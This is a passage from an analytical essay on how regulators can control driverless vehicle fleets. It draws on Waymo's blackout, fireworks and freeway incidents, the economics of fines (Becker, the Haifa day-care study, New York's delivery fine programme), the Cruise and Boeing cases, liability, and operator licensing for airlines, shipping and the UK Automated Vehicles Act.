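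So far, the evidence points mainly to a product fault shared by the whole fleet, with some human error in remote assistance. How Waymo compares with human drivers is unknown. NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Without that figure, nobody can turn a count of violations into a rate.

### The San Francisco power cut

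On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's cars began stopping in the streets. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reports almost 1,600 stoppages. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some probably stopped more than once.

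Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a blackout. It also acknowledged that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog, and that slow answers added to the congestion. Asking for confirmation is sensible for one car, but when hundreds of cars ask during the same blackout, there can be too few assistants to answer promptly.

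Emergency services also had to compete for Waymo's staff. San Francisco's dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, as Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) reports. Waymo told state regulators in January that its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

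Of Waymo's four episodes, this is the clearest case of overload. Philip Koopman, who has written about requirements gaps, told Fortune (2025) that it appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo decided how many assistants to have available and when to take cars off the road. It eventually told the fleet to pull over and returned the cars to their depots in waves. To judge whether it should have done so sooner, an investigator would need to know how many assistants were on duty and how long the queue was through the evening.

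Koopman's verdict leaves out a change that engineers could make to the car. Waymo afterwards gave its fleet an update with more information about regional power cuts, Smart Cities Dive reports. If cars with this information request fewer confirmations during a blackout, the same number of assistants can support more cars. A specification could require this, but only if its writers anticipated a blackout affecting 1,000 cars at once. California also regulates the operator's response, requiring companies to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

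### The fireworks on 4 July 2026

San Francisco had another blockage on Independence Day. More than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). In a letter to the state's transportation secretary, Mayor Lurie wrote that the cars had struggled with the growing crowds even before the show. By its end, they had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses.

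The limited resource this time seems to have been road space. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, has said that the cars travel in a long line, and if the one in front stops because it can't handle a situation, those behind it stop too. The line can then close a road, where a single stopped car would only be an inconvenience.

The evidence about the cause is thin, though. Lurie's letter describes only the effects, and a city supervisor has asked Waymo for an explanation. The cars may have shared a weakness in dealing with dense crowds, which would be a product fault, or the company may have let too many cars enter an area that it knew would be full, or both. Human drivers also get stuck after fireworks. Waymo responded that it had successfully supported other large events, including World Cup matches, which suggests that crowds alone don't always stop the cars. The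 number of cars and the layout of the site may therefore have mattered.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Within a year, California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways because they had repeatedly driven into closed construction zones.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the early history. On 11 and 19 April 2026, in six events, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed its operations and resumed. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. It updated them in June and began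 to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Passengers could book freeway rides again from late July.

The problem recurred on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues Waymo's driverless permits, then barred the company from driverless operation on every freeway in the state. The order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the company's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*).

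Waymo said that the latest incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides outside California, although the DMV has no authority there. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The DMV's restriction in California lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. News outlets had reported no change to the order by early December 2026.

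The evidence for a product fault is strong here, because seven cars made much the same mistake on one day and Waymo attributed it to the driving system. The incidents in November suggest that the June update was incomplete, although there were too few to tell whether the rate per mile had gone down. Company decisions mattered too. An operator can route its cars around a planned closure without waiting for better software, and the June remedy included operational changes of this kind. Waymo also chose when to return to the freeways.

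Software updates at least let the company act quickly on a shared fault, as with Tesla's recall. Waymo installed the school bus fix in all 3,067 cars in 12 days. When its software allowed cars to drive into standing water, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps before it had a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA (2026).

### What Waymo's crash rates show

Four embarrassing episodes may be weak evidence of how safe the cars are overall, and Waymo's overall figures are impressive. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, published in *Traffic Injury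 Prevention* in 2025, found similar reductions over 56.7 million miles.

These results are good evidence about ordinary crashes. They also change the argument about total exposure, because a larger fleet should reduce injuries if it replaces human driving and its rate stays this low. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet fivefold to 20,000 cars. If the crash rate per mile stayed constant, Waymo cars would have five times as many crashes, but there would be fewer crashes overall if people would otherwise have driven those miles.

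The figures are much less informative about events that affect the whole fleet, partly because they count crashes. A car that blocks a fire engine doesn't raise the crash rate, even if somebody dies in the fire, nor does a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The average also combines different roads and software versions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw definitive conclusions. Freeway rides for the public began only in November 2025, so a weakness in freeway construction zones would hardly show in a total that goes back years.

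The number of miles can also give false confidence about events that affect the whole fleet at once. If a type of crash occurs independently in each mile and has never happened in 270 million miles, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about one per 90 million miles. But a citywide blackout is one event, however many cars are on the road. If a fleet had been through ten such emergencies without a death, the same method would put the upper limit on the chance of at least one death in the next emergency at 26%. Going through more emergencies would reduce that uncertainty, as would realistic simulations and drills, but driving more miles on ordinary days would barely reduce it.

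Still, rare events would have to be extremely harmful to cancel the benefit that Waymo reports. Suppose that, over the same number of miles, human drivers would seriously injure 100 people a year and a driverless fleet would seriously injure five. A shared failure once every ten years would have to seriously injure 950 people to make the fleet as harmful as the drivers it replaced. A blocked street is very unlikely to injure that many people, but a faulty update that reached 20,000 cars on the same day conceivably could.

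The averages are therefore strong evidence for keeping the cars on the road, but not for letting them drive everywhere. A regulator can restrict driving in the conditions where a fleet has done badly and keep most of the benefit. California's order, for example, barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, while the company continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on other streets.

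## When paying the fine costs less than refusing the order

A regulator who can't build a limit into the product can still fine the company for breaking a rule. Suppose a customer orders groceries to a street with no free legal space, so the van would have to double-park. The delivery company would earn a margin of m on the order. The fine for double-parking is F, and p is the probability that the company has to pay it. The expected fine is p × F, and a company that cares only about profit accepts the order when

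m > pF.

If an order has a $6 margin and the stop it requires carries a 2% chance of a $115 fine, the expected fine is $2.30. The company accepts the order and is $3.70 better off on average. To make refusal the better choice, the city would have to penalise more than 5.2% of such stops (6 ÷ 115) or raise the fine above $300 (6 ÷ 0.02).

A large fleet makes fines predictable. If 1,000 vans each make 30 deliveries a day and one delivery in ten needs an illegal stop, the company makes 3,000 illegal stops a day. It pays about 60 tickets, or $6,900, and earns $18,000 on the orders. The daily number of tickets would rarely fall below 45 or rise above 75, so the finance department can budget for them as a regular operating expense.

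The margin m is what the company loses by refusing the order, but it can often comply for less. If parking legally around the corner costs $1.50 in extra time, an expected fine of $2.30 is enough to make the van park there. The same fine can fail on a street where parking legally takes longer.

Refusing an order can also cost more than the profit on it, because a supermarket whose orders are refused too often may move its contract to a rival. Such competition already exists in China, where some platforms quote prices below the break-even point for driverless delivery vehicles, according to Yicai Global's *Price War Endangers Earnings at China’s Driverless Delivery Vehicle Makers*. One remedy under discussion is to carry one client's parcels by day and another's by night. A company in this position earns little on each order but can't easily afford to lose a client.

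The probability p is the chance that someone notices the violation and writes a ticket, the ticket survives any appeal, and the city collects the money. Even if a ticket is certain, it costs the company nothing until the city collects. New York recovered more than $9 million in idling fines that Amazon had left unpaid, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026).

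### Becker's analysis of punishment

The economist Gary Becker published the standard analysis of this kind of decision, *Crime and Punishment*, in 1968 (reprinted as Becker, 1974). It assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Offences therefore fall when conviction becomes more likely or punishment more severe.

Becker then asked how many offences a society should tolerate, since preventing all of them would cost too much. He looked for the policy that minimises the total loss, L:

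L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences and f is the punishment for each conviction. D is the net damage, meaning the harm to others minus the gain to offenders, and C is the cost of police and courts. The last term is what the punishments cost society. For fines, b is about zero, because the money the offender loses goes to somebody else. For prison, b is greater than one, since taxpayers also pay for guards and buildings. Becker therefore favoured fines wherever offenders could pay them.

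If detection is certain and costs nothing, the best fine equals the harm that one more offence does. People then offend only when they gain more than others lose. If the probability of detection, p, is less than one, the fine, F, has to be larger than the harm, H. For a company that cares only about the average outcome, a simple rule is F = H ÷ p.

Suppose a double-parked van costs other road users $2 in delay. If the chance of a fine, p, is 2%, the fine should be $100, so $115 is about right. The company should then accept the $6 order, because it gains more than other road users lose. If the delay costs them $20, the fine should be $1,000. With a $115 fine, the company still earns an average of $3.70 from such an order.

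For offenders indifferent to risk, only the product of p and f matters. A city could then save money by catching almost nobody and imposing enormous fines. Becker saw obstacles to this, including that judges and juries might be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe. He also accepted that fines alone are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay.

### The day-care experiment

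Becker's analysis predicts that a new fine will reduce the behaviour it punishes if nothing else changes. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay when parents came late.

For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. They then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres and made no change at the other four. Parents who came at least ten minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. The table gives the average number of late arrivals per centre each week, calculated from the published data.

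| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. In Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation, parents learned from the fine what a centre would do about lateness. The contract didn't mention lateness, so before the fine parents could imagine that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as exclude the child. The fine led them to believe that paying 10 shekels was the worst that could happen. That was also a reasonable price, since a babysitter in Israel earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents rarely came more than half an hour late.

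Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine has this effect, and they expect a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Later evidence suggests that a fine's design also matters. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining parents for late pickups at its 32 leisure centres in 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden on staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. All the centres introduced the fine together, so there was no control group, and something else may have caused part of the fall.

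In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the Haifa situation to people in an online survey, who said they would be late less often if there were a fine. People's predictions about their own behaviour are weaker evidence than what the parents in Haifa did. But the Haifa experiment had only ten centres, so it shows that a small fine can backfire, not that small fines usually do.

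A delivery company probably knows the schedule of fines before it buys its first van, so it would learn less from being fined than the parents did. The French result may be more relevant, since the French parents knew that the town could do something worse than fine them. Driverless vans also remove a restraint that doesn't depend on money, which is the embarrassment a human driver feels when facing the passengers of a bus he has blocked.

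### New York's reduced fines for delivery companies

For many years, New York City has charged delivery companies less than the full fine for parking tickets. Large companies that join its Stipulated Fine Program give up the right to contest tickets and pay a preset amount for each one. A similar programme serves smaller firms. In *How Does the City Collect Parking Fines from Delivery Companies*, a paper from the city's Independent Budget Office, Rosenberg reports that between 2010 and 2018 companies in the two programmes paid about $54 million a year for an average of 828,000 violations.

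In the 2018 fiscal year, United Parcel Service (UPS) received 254,868 tickets under the larger programme and paid $14.4 million, or about $57 per ticket. The ten companies that paid the most together saved up to $20.4 million, assuming they would otherwise have paid every ticket in full. Many tickets cost nothing. The larger programme covered 1.3 million tickets that year, but companies in both programmes together paid for only 678,100.

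The standard fine for double-parking was $115, but companies in the programme paid $35 in 2019, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Program to Absolve Scofflaw Truckers Is Costing Us Big Time*. The City of New York later planned to raise this to $65. Streetsblog NYC's *A ‘Fine’ Mess* reports that by the 2024 fiscal year it was $80, and the city was proposing to cut it to $65. The table applies these amounts to the invented $6 order.

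| Cost of a double-parking ticket | Expected cost if 2% of stops get a ticket | Share of stops that must get a ticket to deter the company |
|---|---|---|
| $115 | $2.30 | 5.2% |
| $80 | $1.60 | 7.5% |
| $65 | $1.30 | 9.2% |
| $35 | $0.70 | 17.1% |

The city denies giving companies a discount. Its Department of Finance says it sets each amount according to how often companies win at hearings. If judges dismiss 15% of the tickets for a $100 violation, companies in the programme pay $85 per ticket. Dismissals are common because New York allows commercial vehicles to make some quick delivery stops that look illegal. When the city tightened that exception in March 2020, judges upheld more double-parking tickets, so the city planned to increase the amount from $35 to $65.

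On this account, the programme leaves the expected fine unchanged and saves the cost of hearings. Figures for the 2024 fiscal year broadly support the city's position on revenue. The programme reduced $60.7 million in tickets by about 24%, while companies outside it had 26.6% of their tickets dismissed. Participants paid 99.1% of what they owed, compared with roughly 89% for other companies.

The programme's effect on behaviour is harder to defend. A company outside the programme has to keep delivery records and send someone to argue its case. Joining removes that expense, so a double-parking ticket costs the company less overall even if the average payment stays the same. Double-parking made up 8.3% of tickets for companies in the programme and 3.5% for those outside it. A trucking consultant told Streetsblog NYC that the need to prove a quick delivery discourages outsiders from double-parking.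 The figures are consistent with that explanation but don't establish it, because companies that often have to double-park also have the most reason to join, and the figures are shares of tickets rather than rates per delivery.

### Waymo's parking tickets in San Francisco

Waymo's driverless taxis received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and mid-July 2026, with fines totaling $957,008. Gazetteer SF obtained the figures from the city's transport agency for *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The average fine was $115, the same as in the invented example. In 2024, Waymo received 589 tickets.

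Much of the increase in Waymo's tickets came from fleet growth. Its Bay Area fleet grew by about half, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Tickets rose faster, from about 80 a week in 2025 to about 145 a week in the first half of 2026. The comparison is rough because the ticket figures cover only San Francisco, while the fleet figures cover the whole Bay Area.

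The fines cost Waymo very little per trip. Its roughly 4,000 cars make more than half a million trips a week across all its cities, or about 125 each. If the Bay Area cars make as many, they get about one ticket per thousand trips, or 11 cents a trip. The figure would be somewhat higher for trips within San Francisco alone.

Waymo's most common parking violation was stopping in spaces reserved for buses and other specific vehicles, which led to 2,038 tickets, according to Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026). Other violations included double-parking and blocking bicycle lanes. Three locations accounted for 15% of the tickets, and one address near Fisherman's Wharf accounted for 577.

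Waymo says it pays its tickets "like any other driver", is working with the city on the problem and has a driving system that keeps learning. It told *The Washington Post* in 2025 that its cars sometimes stop briefly in a commercial loading zone when the alternatives are to stop on a congested main road or far from the passenger's destination. Philip Koopman, the safety researcher who criticised how Waymo managed its fleet during the power cut, said that "the amount of money for a ticket is nothing to Waymo", according to Electrek.

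### What the tickets can and can't show

Waymo's parking tickets alone don't show that the company weighed the fines and decided to break the law. A company that had never considered the fines would also get tickets if its software misread the kerb. The Next Web's *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* favours that explanation for Texas, where 64 of Waymo's 83 citations involved tow-away zones, as could happen if every car made the same mistake.

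Still, a mistake can become a choice once the company knows about it. After the first hundred tickets at one address, Waymo could have programmed its cars not to stop there, perhaps with only a change to the map. We would need the dates of the 577 tickets to judge how long Waymo left the problem alone.

In such a case, the fine affects whether the company fixes the software, rather than whether it accepts a particular trip. At the 2026 rate, Waymo pays about $870,000 a year in San Francisco. If a proper fix took five engineers a year and cost $2 million, it would take more than two years of savings in local fines to cover it. This comparison supports Koopman's view better than Waymo's wealth does. In Becker's analysis, a rich company and a poor one compare the same fine with the same cost of complying, so the fine should depend on the harm, not the company's size.

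There may also be nowhere legal to stop. UPS made this argument about New York in FreightWaves' *New York City hit UPS with $23M in parking fines in 2019* (2020), blaming cities for giving most of the kerb to private cars. If UPS is right, higher fines would mainly raise delivery prices or stop deliveries to some streets, and more loading bays would help more. Comparing Waymo with human taxi drivers at the same addresses could test this explanation. If the drivers find legal places and Waymo's cars don't, the shortage of space can't be the whole reason.

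Finally, the fine may already be about right. If the harm a stop does to other people, valued in dollars, is less than the expected fine, and the stop saves the passenger a long walk, a city has little reason to prevent it. Nobody appears to have measured the harm from Waymo's illegal stops or counted how many went without a ticket, so we cannot say whether $115 is too low.

### When a price is enough

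In *Prices and Sanctions*, the legal scholar Robert Cooter (1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay for doing something permitted, from a sanction, which is imposed for doing something forbidden. He recommended prices when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is desirable, and sanctions when they know what people should do but can't easily measure the harm. A summary by Living Economics adds that prices work particularly well when the cost of complying differs widely between people. With a sanction, the cost jumps at the line between lawful and unlawful conduct. Most people obey a reasonable rule of this kind, so the exact size of the sanction matters less.

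*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) draws a related distinction between liability rules and property rules. Under a liability rule, anyone may override another person's right by paying an amount that officials set, while a property rule requires that person's consent. A parking fine that companies treat as a business expense resembles a liability rule for road space. Few people would accept such a rule for a pedestrian's life.

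Double-parking is a difficult case because it usually does little harm but occasionally does catastrophic harm. Suppose an ordinary stop causes $2 of delay, but one stop in a million holds up an ambulance long enough for someone to die. If the city values preventing a death at $13 million, close to the US Transportation Department's figure, this adds $13 to the average harm per stop. The expected fine should then be $15 and the ticket $750, so the company should refuse the $6 order.

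But charging $15 for every stop would discourage harmless stops on wide roads, while a company with a very profitable order could still pay to block the exit of a fire station. A city could instead charge for stops on wide roads and prohibit those that block emergency exits. With driverless vans, it could enforce the prohibition without fines by requiring makers to program the forbidden places into the vehicle's map, a limit that the product can sense and act on.

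Prices work best for harms that are small, easy to measure and compensable. Prohibitions make more sense when a mistake could kill someone, or when officials learn too little about violations to estimate p. Understaffing in a remote-assistance centre has both problems. Traffic officers cannot see it from the street, and its worst consequences occur on rare days.

### Fines in a simulated robotaxi market

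In *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated how a profit-seeking robotaxi company would respond to penalties. Their model covered 12 districts of southern Manhattan, with demand based on taxi records from one afternoon and evening in 2013. A machine-learning system ran the company's 850 cars, setting fares and moving empty cars between districts. It learned by trial and error to maximise profit. Travellers could take public transport instead.

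In one set of simulations, the regulator penalised fares more than 20% above the historical level. Without a penalty, 22% of travellers faced such fares. The share fell to 17%, 6% and 1% as the penalty rose. At the highest level, the company's profit after penalties was only 2.3% lower than without regulation, and it paid just $28 in penalties over the whole period, compared with $230 at the lowest level. Because a fine that deters violations brings in little money, the $54 million a year that New York collects from delivery companies is better evidence of how often they break the rules than of how strictly the city deters them.

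With the cheaper fares, more people wanted rides at busy times, and the number who gave up waiting more than doubled, from 309 to 667.

Penalties for poor service were less effective. The regulator wanted the company to serve at least 60% of travel requests in every district. Without penalties, 26% of districts fell short on average, and the heaviest penalties reduced this only to 16%. Shortfalls persisted in the evening peak, when almost every car was in use and moving cars between districts mostly shifted the shortage from one district to another. When the regulator was also a learning system that could adjust the penalties every hour, it lowered them during the peak, when they had little effect. Increasing the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars, under the same regulatory priorities, cut the share of districts below the target from 19% to 9%.

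A fine works on the delivery company only if the company can still comply when it faces the decision. It can't hire trained assistants in the middle of a blackout, so a penalty for slow answers would have to be large and predictable enough to affect how many people the company hired months earlier.

The simulation examined prices and service, not safety. It also assumed that the regulator detected every violation and that the company cared only about profit, which makes fines look more effective than they might be in a real city. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) approaches a similar problem through rewards. It calculates how much a city would have to pay operators so that none could gain by departing from the city's plan. That amount depends on what each operator would gain by departing, just as the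 fine needed to stop an order depends on the company's margin.

### Losing a permit

A company may also fear losses much larger than a fine. If an illegal stop raises the chance of some larger loss, T, by a small amount, q, the company accepts the order when

m > pF + qT.

Suppose losing its permit would cost the delivery company $200 million. With the same $6 order and expected fine of $2.30, refusing would be the better choice even if an illegal stop raised the chance of losing the permit by only one in 54 million. But this risk deters managers only if they believe it is real, and they have little reason to believe it if the regulator has never withdrawn a permit over parking.

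The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, shows how far the two kinds of loss can differ. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. It struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA.

Three authorities later penalised Cruise over what it had told or failed to tell them. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA and $500,000 to settle a criminal case with the US Justice Department. GM reported losses of about $2.7 billion on Cruise in 2023, so the penalties, which totalled $2.1 million, equalled less than seven hours of that year's losses.

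The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about them. Two days later, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

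Losing the permits clearly hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It was probably not the only reason for the closure, since GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The threat of losing the permits also didn't make Cruise report the crash fully. Managers under pressure may underestimate a large but unlikely loss, so the threat of one may not deter them.

### The Alaska Airlines door plug

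In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. The violations included hundreds of breaches of quality rules at Boeing's factory near Seattle and a supplier's factory in Kansas. The FAA also alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the company's delegated safety unit to approve an aircraft that didn't meet the standards, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule.

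Boeing's revenue in 2024 was about $66.5 billion, so it took in the amount of the proposed fine every 25 minutes. The other consequences were much more expensive. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the type for about three weeks, and Boeing paid Alaska Airlines roughly $160 million in compensation for early 2024 alone, about fifty times the proposed fine. The FAA also capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and didn't raise the cap until October 2025.

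The production limit addressed the incentive more directly than the fine did. If a factory hurries to deliver more aircraft, a fine of a few million dollars only slightly reduces the benefit of hurrying. A limit on output removes much of that benefit while it is in force.

### Liability and insurance

People who suffer harm can also sue. Cruise reportedly agreed to pay the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million, several times its fines. In August 2025, a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal 2019 crash involving Autopilot. Tesla contested the verdict, but even the possibility of such a payment gives a company a reason to spend more on safety.

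Liability works best when one identifiable victim suffers a serious injury and can prove what caused it. If a thousand people each lose ten minutes behind a stopped van, hardly any of them will sue. If a stopped van delays a fire engine, a family whose house burns down may struggle to prove that an earlier arrival would have saved it. The delivery company can therefore expect to compensate most of the people its vans hit, but to pay for very little of the disruption its fleet causes.

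A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $1 million a year would remove the risk. The measure is well worth buying, because it prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year. But a company worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it won't buy the measure if it cares only about profit.

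Compulsory insurance can correct this. If the law required $1 billion of cover, an insurer would have to charge a premium of at least $10 million a year, and the company would save money by buying the safety measure to reduce that premium. Legal minimums have been far lower. California, for instance, has required companies testing driverless cars to show they can cover $5 million in damages.

The insurer also has to know whether the company uses the measure. It can check a brake or a sensor once, but staffing may change from one shift to the next. An insurer that can't tell careful companies from careless ones has to charge them the same premium, so spending the $1 million doesn't lower a company's premium.

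## Licensing and auditing the operating company

An operator licence is a regulator's permission for a company to run a service, and the regulator can limit, suspend or withdraw it. The regulator can demand to see the company's rosters before service starts, whereas an insurer that can't see them has to guess how carefully the company works. Airlines and shipping companies have long worked under such permissions, but governments are still deciding what a licence for driverless vehicles should contain.

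### Airlines

An airline needs an operator licence, called an air operator certificate, as well as aircraft with a type certificate. In the United States, the FAA issues this certificate with operations specifications, which list the aircraft the airline may use, the areas it may serve and its maintenance arrangements. To add a new type of aircraft, the airline has to ask the FAA to amend the specifications.

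Separate rules set numerical limits on workload and staffing. A US passenger airline must have one flight attendant for every 50 seats. Two pilots without a relief crew may fly for up to eight or nine hours in a duty period, depending on when they start, and need ten hours' rest beforehand. Inspectors can easily check compliance with these limits because airlines log every flight and pilots do much the same work everywhere.

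Since 2018, US airlines have also had to run a four-part safety management system. The safety policy makes a named executive accountable for safety. Risk management requires staff to look for hazards before the airline changes how it operates, for instance by opening ten new routes. Assurance checks that the precautions work, and promotion trains staff and encourages them to report problems. The airline decides how much risk is acceptable, and the FAA judges whether its process is sound. An airline must therefore examine its own growth, but the system doesn't limit that growth.

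The FAA can limit an airline's growth, but it did so late and only in part with ValuJet, a low-cost airline that started in 1993 with two aircraft and had about 50 by early 1996. In February 1996, the FAA told ValuJet to ask for approval before adding aircraft or destinations. Some FAA staff recommended certifying the airline again from the beginning, but the agency did not act on the recommendation. In May, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had wrongly packed oxygen generators as cargo, and the NTSB faulted ValuJet for supervising the contractor poorly.

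New limits on pilots' night duty in India took full effect in November 2025. IndiGo, the country's largest airline, had too few pilots to comply and cancelled thousands of flights in early December. The government ordered it to cut its schedule by 10% to match its staff. The aviation regulator also temporarily exempted IndiGo from some of the new limits so that it could get passengers moving again. It is hard to enforce a licence against an operator that a country depends on, and a city that gets its groceries from one driverless fleet could face the same problem.

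### Shipping companies

After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, the United Nations' International Maritime Organization adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code. It became compulsory for passenger ships and tankers in 1998 and for most other large cargo ships in 2002.

The code requires two certificates. The company gets a document of compliance after an audit of its safety management system, and each ship gets a safety management certificate after an audit on board. Both last up to five years, with further checks in between. If the authorities withdraw the company's document, all its ships lose their certificates too, which can stop the whole fleet from operating.

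Each company must also name someone ashore who has a duty to monitor safety and direct access to top management. On the Herald's sister ship, the master's request for warning lights went to managers who mocked it. Under the code, he could have taken it to this person.

The code requires the company to crew its ships appropriately, but the country that registers a ship sets its minimum crew in a separate document. Countries compete for registrations, so they have some reason to keep the number low, and a ship that meets the minimum can still have too few crew for them to stay awake on watch. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents between 1994 and 2003 and reported that a third of the groundings involved a tired officer alone on the bridge at night.

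It is hard to tell how much the code has helped. An expert group convened by the International Maritime Organization concluded in 2005 that companies which embraced the code had benefited, and it recommended reducing the paperwork. But the group relied heavily on questionnaires and couldn't separate the code's effect from that of other changes in shipping.

### Britain's separate licence for operators

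Britain has gone furthest in separating the two permissions for driverless vehicles. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), the transport secretary can authorise a vehicle, or every vehicle of a type, if it can drive itself safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. A company called the authorised self-driving entity then has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet that standard.

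The Act also allows the government to license the operator of any vehicle that has no responsible person on board. The operator would have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys. It would have to be competent, reputable and financially sound, and the government could attach conditions to its licence.

Licensing the operator separately from authorising the vehicle matters when something goes wrong. The transport secretary can suspend a vehicle's authorisation on suspicion that it no longer meets the requirements, while officials investigate, and the suspension takes effect as soon as the notice is issued. But if the authorisation covers a type, suspending it also affects every other company that runs vehicles of that type. With a separate licence, a regulator could stop an operator that had too few remote assistants without affecting the others.

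The Act also makes it an offence for a company to give officials false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to fail to provide safety information when required. Managers who knowingly go along with this also commit the offence and face up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of incident that then kills or seriously injures someone. The risk of prison gives executives a more personal reason to report fully than fines on the company, such as those Cruise paid for leaving things out of its reports on the 2023 crash.

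Most of this is not yet in force. The law firm CMS (2026) expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, leaves much undecided. It confirms that operator licences would cover driverless delivery vans, but asks what rules should apply to remote assistants' working hours and what should determine how many vehicles one assistant may support.

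Until then, driverless operators can apply to a pilot scheme, which also covers freight. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) describes an operator audit like the one for an airline. Officials first read the operator's policies on safety, training, maintenance and incidents, then visit the site before launch to see whether staff follow them. The operator should show how remote assistance works, what happens if the connection fails and how it manages working hours and fatigue. It must report certain events, such as collisions, within 24 hours of learning about them.

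A successful applicant gets a vehicle special order, which exempts its vans from some ordinary rules and imposes conditions. The order identifies each van, so a delivery company with an order for 10 vans can't put another 990 on the road without going back to the officials, who can ask whether it has hired more assistants. The Department for Transport also expects more detailed security evidence from riskier deployments, and it counts the number of vehicles as a risk factor.

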